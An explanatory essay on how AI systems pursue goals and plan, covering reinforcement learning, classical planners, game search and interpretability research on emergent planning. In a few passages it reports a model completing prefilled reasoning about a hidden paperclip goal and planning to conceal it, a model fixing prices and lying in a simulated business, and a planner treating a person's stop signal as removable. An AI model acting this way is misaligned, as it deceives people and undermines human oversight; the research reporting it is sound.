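A robot that uses a Q-table behaves like the rats with 500 presses. Suppose people in the office stop wanting cans and send the robot a message saying so. None of its five stored values is specifically for cans, so the message doesn't change any of them. The robot keeps searching until enough unrewarded searches have lowered the values. The planning robot stores the reward for a can separately, so it could set that number to zero and choose differently on its next move.

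### Predicting the next token

A language model's first and longest phase of training, called pre-training, resembles imitation, except that the recorded behaviour is writing. The model takes a stretch of text, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that followed and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a confident wrong guess is penalised much more than a hesitant one. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again.

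This procedure does not reward the model for bringing anything about. But people write about characters who want things, so predicting text well requires some model of what those characters would do. In an example from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model that had only been pre-trained was given a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. The model continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference that hurt Linda's chances. It had to keep track of David's ambition and Linda's ignorance, but it did not need a goal of getting David the job. Given a different opening, the same model would have written a loyal friend just as readily.

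On this view, which Marks and colleagues credit to several earlier writers, a language model simulates characters, and the goals belong to the characters. An AI assistant is one such character. Developers lay the text out as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", and the model predicts the Assistant's lines. In a later phase, called post-training, developers adjust the model's weights to make those lines more helpful and accurate. According to Marks and colleagues, who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, this mostly refines the Assistant's personality.

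Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning, an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips, then planned how to keep it hidden. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of the model's post-training encouraged an interest in paperclips, and think the idea more likely came from pre-training. An AI obsessed with paperclips is a common character in writing about AI takeover, and the model probably supplied the secret that such a character would have.

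A character's goals can still cause harm despite that origin. If a program carries out the commands in the Assistant's lines, the predicted actions actually happen. Told to maximise profits in a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. A competitor would lose money whether the plan belonged to the network or to a character it was simulating.

### When a character becomes a disposition

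The simulator view best fits a model that has only been pre-trained, since its characters disappear when the text turns to something else. Post-training, by contrast, repeatedly pushes the same weights towards one character, which then appears in every conversation. One could reasonably object that enough of this training turns the character from a role into a stable disposition of the network itself.

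Marks and colleagues report an experiment that supports the objection. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose the model's task, with heads for a harmless probability problem and tails for helping to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words rather than the Assistant's. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The preference for the harmless task appeared across 50 versions of the experiment, which varied the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each. Before post-training, the model usually put both sides near 50%.

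A pure predictor of text has no basis for predicting that coins favour pleasant tasks, so post-training had clearly changed more than the Assistant's own lines. It is less clear whether the network acquired preferences of its own or the Assistant's traits simply leak into other text. The result also does not show that the model looked ahead to what "tails" would lead to, because a learned aversion to anything associated with the harmful task would produce the same numbers.

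Other evidence, however, suggests that the network has no strong goal of its own. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as a fragment of a computer file and, much as a model without post-training might, filled in the rest instead of writing a poem. If the network had such a goal, one would expect to see signs of it outside the conversation format too.

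Marks and colleagues are unsure how far their account applies. They expect that much more post-training would create opportunities for goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no character, although they did not find the account less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a model trained to keep users engaged learns to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole would then act as if it had the goal of holding the user's attention, even though none of its characters did.

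### How learned responses fail

Training spares developers from listing every case, but the training examples still have to cover the kinds of case that matter. An early version of ALVINN, trained on artificial roads that were straighter than the test road, had trouble with a sharp curve. When trained on real roads, the network could forget what it had learned about curves after a long straight stretch and steer straight ahead even where the road curved. Pomerleau therefore kept a varied set of 200 images in memory and replaced mainly those the network already handled well.

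Language models have seen far more examples, yet a familiar cue can still trigger the wrong response. They sometimes give bizarre answers to slightly altered versions of well-known riddles. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model correctly concluded in its private reasoning that it does, but began its answer with "No" before correcting itself. They attribute this habit-like error to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, which may arise because such questions are so often tricks.

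A response can also fail in a familiar situation if the world has changed since the system learned it. Suppose the can-collecting robot's charger breaks after its values have settled, and the robot always takes the action with the highest value. It goes to the charger, earns nothing and still has a low battery. The update lowers the value of recharging by only 1%, because the new estimate uses the highest value stored for a low battery, which is still the value of recharging. The robot makes seven useless trips before waiting has the higher value. It waits twice, then returns to the broken charger, because the value of waiting also depended on being able to recharge later and has now fallen too.

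This robot at least keeps learning. If its developers had switched learning off once the values stopped changing, as they might for a finished product, it would do no better than the robot with the two-entry table.

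## How planning turns a goal into actions

The can-collecting robot kept returning to a broken charger because its table of values held no facts about the charger itself. A planner stores such facts and calculates the values from them.

SRI's robot Shakey was planning routes through several rooms by about 1971, some fifteen years before Brooks built his first layered robot and well before Watkins introduced Q-learning. The early planners could already search through possible actions, but they lacked a broad world model.

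### Shakey's small world

*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects reports from the project, which ran from 1966 to 1972. The robot moved among six rooms and a hallway that contained only large boxes and wedges. Engineers painted these plain red, grey or white to suit the camera and the range-finder, and chose floor tiles with no markings the camera could detect.

For one set of experiments, Shakey's world model consisted of 170 statements in formal logic. They recorded facts such as which doorways joined which rooms, whether anything blocked a doorway, and where each box stood. The model was large for its time, but it let the robot plan competently about little besides boxes and doors. For example, Shakey could not have planned to ask somebody to move a box, because the model contained no people.

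A system can learn its world model instead of having engineers write it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that researchers use the term in several ways, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of how an environment is built or how it changes. A system might learn this from video, a robot's own experience or text. Text contains many descriptions of what people did and what happened next, so learning to predict it may teach a language model something about the consequences of actions. Learning a world model widens the range of things a system could plan about, but doesn't guarantee that its predictions are right.

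### A door, a detour and a button

Suppose a robot has to reach its dock. Arriving earns 10 points, and each step subtracts 1. The shortest route takes 3 steps and is worth 10 − 3 = 7 points, but it goes through a door right beside the robot that somebody later shuts. A detour takes 5 steps and is worth 5 points.

A robot with the fixed rule "go through the door" stops there.

A robot that has learned a value for each route does better, but slowly. It starts with 7 for the door and 5 for the detour, and always tries the route with the higher value. Each push at the shut door costs a step and gets it nowhere, which is a return of −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each failure moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards −1:

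7 + 0.1 × (−1 − 7) = 6.2

6.2 + 0.1 × (−1 − 6.2) = 5.48

5.48 + 0.1 × (−1 − 5.48) ≈ 4.83

After three failures, the door's estimated value falls below the detour's, and the robot switches to the detour. With a learning rate of 0.5, it would switch after a single failure, even if the door was blocked only because someone was standing in the way.

A planner has a goal or, as here, a utility: 10 points for reaching the dock, minus 1 per step. Its world model contains the layout of the building and whether the door is open. A search uses the model to predict where each sequence of steps would lead and adds up the points, and the planner chooses the sequence with the highest total. If the model changes, the planner searches again, which is called replanning. A planner told that the door is shut therefore switches to the detour at once. If nobody tells it, it has to try the door, but it switches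 after one failure if it takes that failure to mean that the door is shut.

If we add a door-opening button beside the robot, and pressing it takes one step, the search finds that pressing the button and then taking the 3 steps through the door earns 10 − 4 = 6 points. That is more than the detour earns, so the robot presses the button. Nobody mentioned the button when setting the goal or rewarded the robot for pressing it. The model only had to include what the button does. The robot with the learned values would first have to press it by chance, and would then need more experience to learn that pressing it was worthwhile.

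The robot does the same calculation for any obstacle its model represents as removable, including a person's stop signal.

### How STRIPS searches

A planner can try every sequence of actions when there is one door and one button, but not when there are many rooms, boxes and actions. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described the planner they were writing for Shakey and explained that applying every action to every situation would produce an impractically large tree of possibilities. STRIPS instead identifies what the goal requires that the current situation lacks.

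STRIPS describes each action in three parts. The preconditions must hold before the robot can act. The delete list contains facts that may stop being true, and the add list contains facts that become true. For example, before the robot can push a box from one place to another, both must be at the starting place. The action deletes those two positions and adds two new ones. STRIPS assumes that everything else stays the same. Without this assumption, a planner might have to prove after every imagined step that the other boxes had not moved.

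The search then goes as follows:

1. Check whether the goal is true in the current model. If it is, stop.
2. If it is not, find what is missing and look for an action that would add it.
3. If that action's preconditions hold, apply it to the model and go back to step 1.
4. If they do not hold, make them a subgoal and work on that first.

When several actions could help, STRIPS keeps them as separate branches and continues with whichever looks most promising.

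In Nilsson and Fikes's example, the robot is at place *a*, object B is at *b* and object C is at *c*. The goal is to have B at *k* and C anywhere except *c*. The robot must be at *c* to push C, so the plan begins with driving there. The goal does not specify where C should end up, so STRIPS leaves the destination blank. It then plans the push of B, which requires the robot to be at *b*. The robot will end up wherever it pushes C, so STRIPS fills in the blank with *b*, which saves a separate trip. The finished plan has three steps: go to *c*, push C to *b*, push B to *k*. In a real room C might well bump into B, but the model in the example has no rule about collisions.

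### The Bellman equation

A STRIPS goal is either satisfied or not. If actions have different costs and uncertain results, the planner needs a number for each state that sums up how good it is to be there. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines that number in terms of the states that could come next:

*V*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> [*R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*)]

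Here *R*(*s*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. The sum is the average value of the possible next states *s′*, weighted by their probabilities. The discount γ and "max" mean the same as in Q-learning. So the value of a state is the expected immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted value the robot can expect afterwards.

In the door example, let γ be 1 and let the value after reaching the dock be 0. One step from the dock, the robot loses 1 for moving and gains 10 for arriving, so that state is worth −1 + 10 = 9. The state before it is worth −1 + 9 = 8, and the starting point, with the door open, is worth 7. Along the detour, the values fall in the same way from 9 next to the dock to 6 one step from the start, so taking the detour from the start is worth −1 + 6 = 5.

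To account for the button, the state has to include both the robot's position and whether the door is open. With the door shut, pressing the button subtracts 1 and leads to the starting point with the door open, which is worth 7. Pressing is therefore worth 6, which becomes the value of the starting point with the door shut.

The equation also works when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the button works with probability *q*, and the robot takes the detour if the button fails. Pressing is then worth −1 + 7*q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 4 + 2*q*. This is more than the detour's value of 5 only if *q* is greater than one half, so the robot should press the button if *q* is 90% but go straight to the detour if *q* is 30%.

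In a larger problem, it may be unclear where to start counting back from. One method is to set every state's value to zero, then repeatedly recalculate them all using the right-hand side of the equation until they stop changing. Q-learning moves its stored values towards a similar quantity, but it has to act and observe the results, whereas a planner that knows the probabilities can do the whole calculation without acting. However, the planner's method needs a value for every state, and a game such as Go has far too many states.

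### When the plan meets the world

A plan can fail if the model it came from is wrong, so Shakey also had a program to supervise its plans, which Fikes (1971) describes in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*. For each point in the plan, the program lists the facts that must hold for the remaining steps to succeed. After every action, it checks these lists, working backwards from the goal, and resumes the plan from the latest point whose facts all hold. It can therefore skip a step that has become unnecessary or repeat one that failed. If none of the lists holds, it calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

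Fikes illustrates this with a robot that has to push three boxes together using a model with several mistakes. The robot bumps into a box that the model does not contain, photographs it, adds it to the model and drives around it. The first box it has to push is not where the model places it. Another picture shows that this box is already next to the second, so the robot skips that push and goes to fetch the third. The door on the way is shut, although the model lists it as open. The robot corrects the model, and STRIPS finds a route through two other doors.

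This was how Fikes expected a run to go, not a record of one. But Nilsson reports that SRI later ran and filmed similar experiments, including one designed to have Shakey find a box blocking its doorway and take another route.

In these experiments, little changed except through the robot's own actions. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called their planner "extremely limited", partly because it assumed that nothing else would change. Gat explains that if the world changes while the robot is still planning, the plan may be out of date before it starts. And after one step goes wrong, the robot may carry out the remaining steps in the wrong place. Gat calls one symptom "running researcher syndrome", because somebody has to chase the robot to reach its emergency stop button.

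Around 1990, at least three groups independently found much the same solution, combining Brooks's fast reactions with a slow planner and adding a layer between them. In Gat's version, the bottom layer, or controller, runs quick feedback loops such as following a wall. It keeps almost no memory, so little of its information can go out of date. Gat does not expect these loops to succeed every time, but they must detect their own failures so that another layer can respond.

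The middle layer, the sequencer, chooses which loop to run next. It stores a record of what has happened so far but normally does not search, because it has to keep pace with events. The top layer, the deliberator, makes predictions and plans in a separate process, and the robot may change its behaviour several times before the deliberator returns a result.

If such a robot came to a shut door, the controller would keep it from hitting the door and report that the robot was stuck. The sequencer might wait and try again while the deliberator planned a detour. The design also let people give a robot a new task without rewriting its control program.

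### Monte Carlo tree search

Board games remove most of the robot's difficulties, because the pieces stay where the players put them and the rules determine the result of every move. The remaining difficulty is the number of possibilities. An empty Go board has 361 points, so there are about 47 million ways to place the first three stones.

DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains how it combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that examines promising moves much more thoroughly than others. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, which indicates how promising it looks, and an estimate of who will win, from −1 to 1.

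The search builds a tree of positions, starting from the current one. For each move *a* from a position *s* it stores the network's probability *P*, the number of times *N* that it has tried the move, and the average value *Q* of the positions it reached that way. It then repeats three steps:

1. **Select.** Starting at the current position, follow the move with the highest *Q* + *U*, and continue like this until reaching a position that is not yet in the tree.
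2. **Expand and evaluate.** Add that position to the tree and run the network on it once.
3. **Back up.** Go back along the path, adding 1 to each *N* and including the new estimate in each *Q*.

The bonus *U* directs some of the search towards moves that it has hardly tried:

*U*(*s*, *a*) = *c* *P*(*s*, *a*) √(Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

The square root contains the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and *c* sets how much the search explores.

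Suppose *c* is 1 and there are two moves. The search has tried the first move 8 times, with *P* = 0.7 and *Q* = 0.5, and the second move once, with *P* = 0.3 and *Q* = 0.6. The square root of the total, 9 tries, is 3. The first move scores 0.5 + 0.7 × 3/9 ≈ 0.73 and the second scores 0.6 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 1.05, so the search tries the second. If the new position turns out to be even, with a value of 0, the second move's average drops to 0.3 and its score to about 0.62, so the search goes back to the first move.

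During training, AlphaGo Zero ran this loop 1,600 times for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds per move. At full strength, it chose the move it had tried most often. Training then adjusted the network so that its move probabilities matched the search results more closely and its estimates better predicted the winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, which provided better training examples.

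### How much search adds

Silver and colleagues also tested the trained network without search by having it play the move it gave the highest probability. They compared the players by Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 with search, at five seconds per move, while the network alone reached 3,055.

For a rating lead of *d* points, the expected score per game is

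1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>).

The manuscript prints the formula with e instead of 10, but only 10 fits its statement that a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. With 10, a lead of 2,130 points gives an expected score of about 0.999995, so the network alone would win roughly one game in 211,000. Nobody played nearly that many games, and the scale is unreliable at such extremes, so it is fairer to say that the network alone would practically never win.

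The network alone was still a strong player, rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which had used search to beat the European champion in 2015. By the same formula, it would score about 37% against that program. It had also learned from millions of games in which search chose every move, so the gap of 2,130 points measures what search adds during play but not what it contributed in training.

### Chess without search

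In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can play chess when another program has done the searching beforehand. They had Stockfish, a leading chess program that relies on search, evaluate every legal move in every position from 10 million human games. Producing these evaluations, about 15 billion in total, would have taken a single process 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict the evaluations. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the best, without examining any replies.

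The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the chess site Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, each of which required it to find every move of the solution. Only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it could not have achieved that result by memorisation. Strong play in a game that people associate with thinking ahead is therefore poor evidence that a program searches when it plays.

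Search still helps, however. Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament that included two other chess programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each with and without search. These were the ratings:

| Program | Network's most probable move | Move with the best predicted value | With 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

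The new network was rated 2299 in the same tournament, 412 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. With that gap, it would score about 8.5% against that version. Its rating against other programs on Lichess was also 2299, so "grandmaster level" describes its results against people.

Better design has since closed some of the gap. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, built a network that slightly outperformed this one with about a thirtieth of the computation per move. Their network also learned from games in which another program had searched before each move. The top programs, such as Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their April 2026 ratings as 3652 and 3444, on a different scale from the Lichess figures.

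As with Pomerleau's steering network, much of the foresight went into preparing the training data. A network could also have learned to look ahead in its internal calculations, but its moves alone would not show whether it had.

Programs that combine search with a trained network are less flexible than pure planners. If the rules of Go were reversed so that the player with less territory won, a planner that searched every line to the end of the game would only need the new scoring rule. AlphaGo Zero usually stops searching well before the end and relies on its network's estimates, which would still be higher for positions that were good under the old rule. It would need retraining, much as the robot with the learned values needed several failures at the door.

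### Where planning fails

A planner with a wrong model can choose a bad plan. If the button beside the door is broken but the model predicts that it will work, the robot presses it and wastes a step. Unless the robot corrects the model, it will keep pressing the button, because the calculation gives the same result every time.

Some errors are also harder to discover than others. When the model lists a shut door as open, the robot soon detects the error because it tries to go through. But if somebody reopens the door and the model still lists it as shut, the robot takes the detour and never gets near enough to detect the change. It loses 2 points on every trip until it explores or someone updates the model.

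Search can make errors worse because it selects the plan with the highest predicted score, and a plan may score highly only because the model's estimate is too high. Suppose a robot compares a hundred plans that are each worth 5, but its model's estimates are off by up to 2 points in either direction. The chosen plan will probably have a predicted score close to 7 but deliver only 5. If the plans differ in quality, the robot could easily choose one worth 4 over one worth 5. Comparing more plans makes it more likely that the search includes a good one, but also that it includes one the model greatly overestimates.

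Even a perfect model does not help if there are too many branches. With about 30 legal moves in a typical chess position, looking three moves ahead for each player gives 30<sup>6</sup>, or 729 million, sequences. Programs therefore skip most branches and stop early on the others, and the answer may lie beyond the point where they stop. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Stockfish's opponent built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated the game as a near-certain win for itself, and its evaluation stayed almost as high for over 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. Monroe and Chalmers's network, without any search, put the probability of a draw at 76% and gave nearly all its weight to the one move that secured it.

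Small prediction errors also compound over long plans, because each prediction starts from the result of the previous one. If each step has a 95% chance of going as predicted, independently of the others, a 3-step plan has an 86% chance of going entirely as predicted, and a 20-step plan only 36%. Replanning after every step reduces the problem, because the robot can start each new plan from what it observes rather than what it predicted. But this works only if the robot notices that something has gone wrong and can still recover, so replanning won't help if it has already driven down a flight of stairs.

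## Planning that arises inside trained networks

The planners described so far were designed with a distinct world model, goal or score, and search. A network trained by reward or on text is not designed with these parts, but looking ahead often improves results, so training may still lead the network to plan in its internal calculations.

Some researchers have approached the question by proving what a capable agent's choices must reveal about its environment. Others have examined the activations of particular networks, which are the numbers a network's units produce as it runs.

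### What a capable agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, whatever its design or training. In the theorem, the agent's policy chooses actions based on both its observations and the goal it is given. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as entering a room, picking up a tool and then pressing a switch. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

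The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 achieves it at least 60% of the time.

Now let *P* be a transition probability of the environment, such as the chance that pressing a button opens a door. If the agent's failure rate is at most δ for all goals up to depth *n*, its policy alone determines an estimate *P̂* of that probability, with an error of at most

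|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a probability of 0.5 and an agent that never fails, the right-hand side is √(0.5 / (*n* − 1)). This is 0.1 at a depth of 51 and 0.01 at a depth of 5,001, so a tenfold gain in accuracy takes about a hundred times the depth. A failure rate of one half raises the maximum error at depth 51 only to about 0.14.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the true probability is 0.01, the error bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability. So an agent could be very capable without having learned that a particular accident is possible.

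In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose a robot has to press the button 100 times, and its goal is either to see the door open at most *k* times or to see it open more than *k* times. It commits to one of these outcomes with its first move, going left for the first and right for the second. A capable robot chooses the more probable outcome, so it might go right when *k* is 20 and left when *k* is 90. If it switches at around 70, the button works about 70% of the time. Someone who knew nothing about the button could learn this from the robot's choices, without looking inside it.

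Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of this method on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Their second theorem shows that even an optimal myopic agent, one whose goals must be met immediately after its first action, need not have a world model. The proof constructs such an agent with a policy that is optimal for any transition probability, so the probability cannot be inferred from the agent's choices. A world model becomes necessary only when an agent has to achieve several subgoals over several steps. This limits Brooks's idea that a robot can use the world as its own model, but does not refute it for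 robots with short, simple tasks.

### A model is not yet a plan

The first theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, but Richens and colleagues state that it does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. For example, the enormous table that Russell and Norvig rejected would satisfy the theorem if it were extended to list the right action for every goal as well as every history. One could extract accurate transition probabilities from this table, but an agent using it would look up each action without comparing possible futures.

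The theorem also applies only to agents that can pursue many different goals. The can-collecting robot's table of values serves one goal, so the theorem does not imply that the table contains a world model.

Richens and colleagues also assumed that the agent observes its whole environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or randomise their actions. For agents that randomise, the failure rate has to be below one half. Otherwise, an agent could answer every bet by tossing a coin, which picks the better alternative half the time, and its choices would give no information. The guarantee is also somewhat weaker. For a probability of 0.5, a depth of 51 and no failures, the bound is about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

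### A Sokoban player that plans

Researchers have to look at a network's calculations to find out whether it plans using what it has learned. The most thorough work of this kind concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned to play a game from reward alone. It had no explicit world model and no search procedure. It ran its internal calculation three times before each move, so it could work something out in stages, but its designers did not specify what. Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does.

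Bush and colleagues first used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one property from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it, and from which side. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off it, and in which direction. The smallest probes had only 160 adjustable numbers and used the activations for a single square, so they could hardly have solved the puzzle themselves. They did far better than probes that received the board directly. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually joined into routes from the boxes to the targets.

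The routes also developed in a way that resembles a search. They grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels a short route appeared first, and a longer one then replaced it because the short one was blocked.

An arrow that a probe can read might still have no effect on the network's next move, so Bush and colleagues tested whether changing the arrows changed what the network did. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally chose the short one. They then added the pattern for "never" to its activations on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Depending on which of its three layers they changed, the network solved 90% to 99% of the player levels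 by the long path and 56% to 81% of the box levels by pushing the box the long way. Random patterns of similar strength had the same effect in about a third of the player levels and 4% to 32% of the box levels.

When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the network ran its calculation 15 more times, and the routes decoded from it predicted the player's later moves more and more accurately. During training, the network began to solve more levels with this extra time only after the arrows had become clear in its activations.

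Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. Certain groups of units, called path channels, each represent movement in one direction. The weights between these channels extend a route one square at a time, and so encode how each action changes a position, which is part of a world model. At an obstacle, the activation turns negative. The same weights carry the negative value back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that another route can take over. Stopping the path channels from carrying information from one step to the next cut the network's solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other channels cut it by 10.5%.

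Taufeeque and colleagues used this understanding to improve the network, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. Long routes tended to fade, so they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, which enabled the network to solve a 40 by 40 level.

This is strong evidence that training without an explicit model can produce a planner, because the probes, the interventions and the weights all support the same account. It is less clear how often this happens, since this setup may favor planning. The network's units are laid out like the board, the network repeats its calculation, and failing to look ahead in Sokoban has severe consequences. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from another type of network and from a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

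### A language model finds its way through a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied some of the same methods to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid, one move at a time. It received the whole grid as text, with one token per square, and reasoned in writing before each move. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

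A small network, trained to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations just before the model began to reason, was right for about 75% of squares. The resulting map was coarse, often marking several neighbouring squares as the goal and missing many of the walls. But its top prediction for the position of the model or the goal was, on average, less than two squares off.

A move that is poor on the real grid may be sensible on a slightly wrong map. Arghal and colleagues therefore worked out the best moves on the decoded map and found that 82.5% of the model's actions were optimal there, fewer than the roughly 87% that were optimal on the real grid. They suggest that the decoded map does worse because it assigns a blurred position to a single square.

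On average, 58% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so chance would produce some of this agreement. Even so, the agreement suggests that some of the errors came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

The activations changed as the model reasoned. A decoder predicted the next action correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after, compared with 25% for guessing. Meanwhile, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. Longer plans were easier to decode before reasoning, though the absolute difference was small. The decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a low bar, however, because a path often continues in the same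 direction for several squares.

The evidence is weakest on whether the model uses the map. Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from a run in which the goal or the model stood on a different square. Copying them into a single layer, at the positions where the researchers had read the map, changed nothing. The model's choice of action changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the tokens that described the grid or at the last token before the action. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about an internal map. The Sokoban interventions changed a specific part of a plan and produced the matching change in behaviour, which nobody has yet done for GPT-OSS-20B in this task.

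### Planning the next word, and the next line

Language models learn to predict one token at a time, but their calculations can involve more than the next token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without the rules or a view of the board. Probes could still recover the positions of the pieces from inside the network. When researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, so next-token training had produced a representation of the game's state that the network used. Othello-GPT did not need to look ahead, however, because the legal moves depend only on the current board.

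Looking ahead is harder to establish in ordinary text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict the future output of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although the task requires no planning. They therefore say a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write the words leading up to that word (backward planning).

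The choice between "a" and "an" can test whether a model plans ahead, because it depends on a word the model has not yet written. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the word after it will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), always wrote "a". The one with 14 billion usually wrote "an" when it was needed. Before it wrote the article, it already had active features for "accountant" (features are patterns of activation that stand for a concept). Switching such features off made "an" less likely. In sentences that a model had got wrong, making the features five times as strong made "an" much more likely, even in the middle-sized models.

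A rhyming couplet allows for planning further ahead than those two words. Hanna and Ameisen describe how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When researchers changed the feature, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed, so this case meets both conditions.

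The Qwen-3 models mostly used a simpler method. Near the end of the second line, they detected that a rhyme was due and retrieved the sound from the end of the first. Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger models to a different rhyme, succeeding in about 40% of cases for perfect rhymes. This also changed the words before the rhyme, but the new words led up to it no better than the original ones had. Most of the backward planning that Hanna and Ameisen found spanned only short phrases such as "in the night".

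Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three families of models and found that a probe can sometimes read information that the model does not use. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break of a couplet could predict the coming rhyme. When Ma and Rui replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, the second line from Google's Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched, because they still relied on the last word of the first line. The main test used only five pairs of couplets, so the exact percentage is uncertain. But Llama has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma, which suggests that size alone does not determine whether a model plans in this way.

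Two other studies looked for plans that extend beyond a line. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined models that write out their reasoning before answering, and reports that their activations sometimes contain a rough signal of the final answer early on. Answers read from this signal were less accurate than the models' answers without written reasoning, so the signal is more like an early guess than a finished plan.

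The second is from October 2026. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues asked four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters to write long stories, and collected 2,000 of them. They divided the stories into events and sorted these by whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the world around them. Probes predicted an event's type at least four events ahead, more accurately than predictions based on how common each type was. But a story's text so far also gives clues to what comes next. The probes had a clear advantage over predictors that used only the text for the next event, and none for later events.

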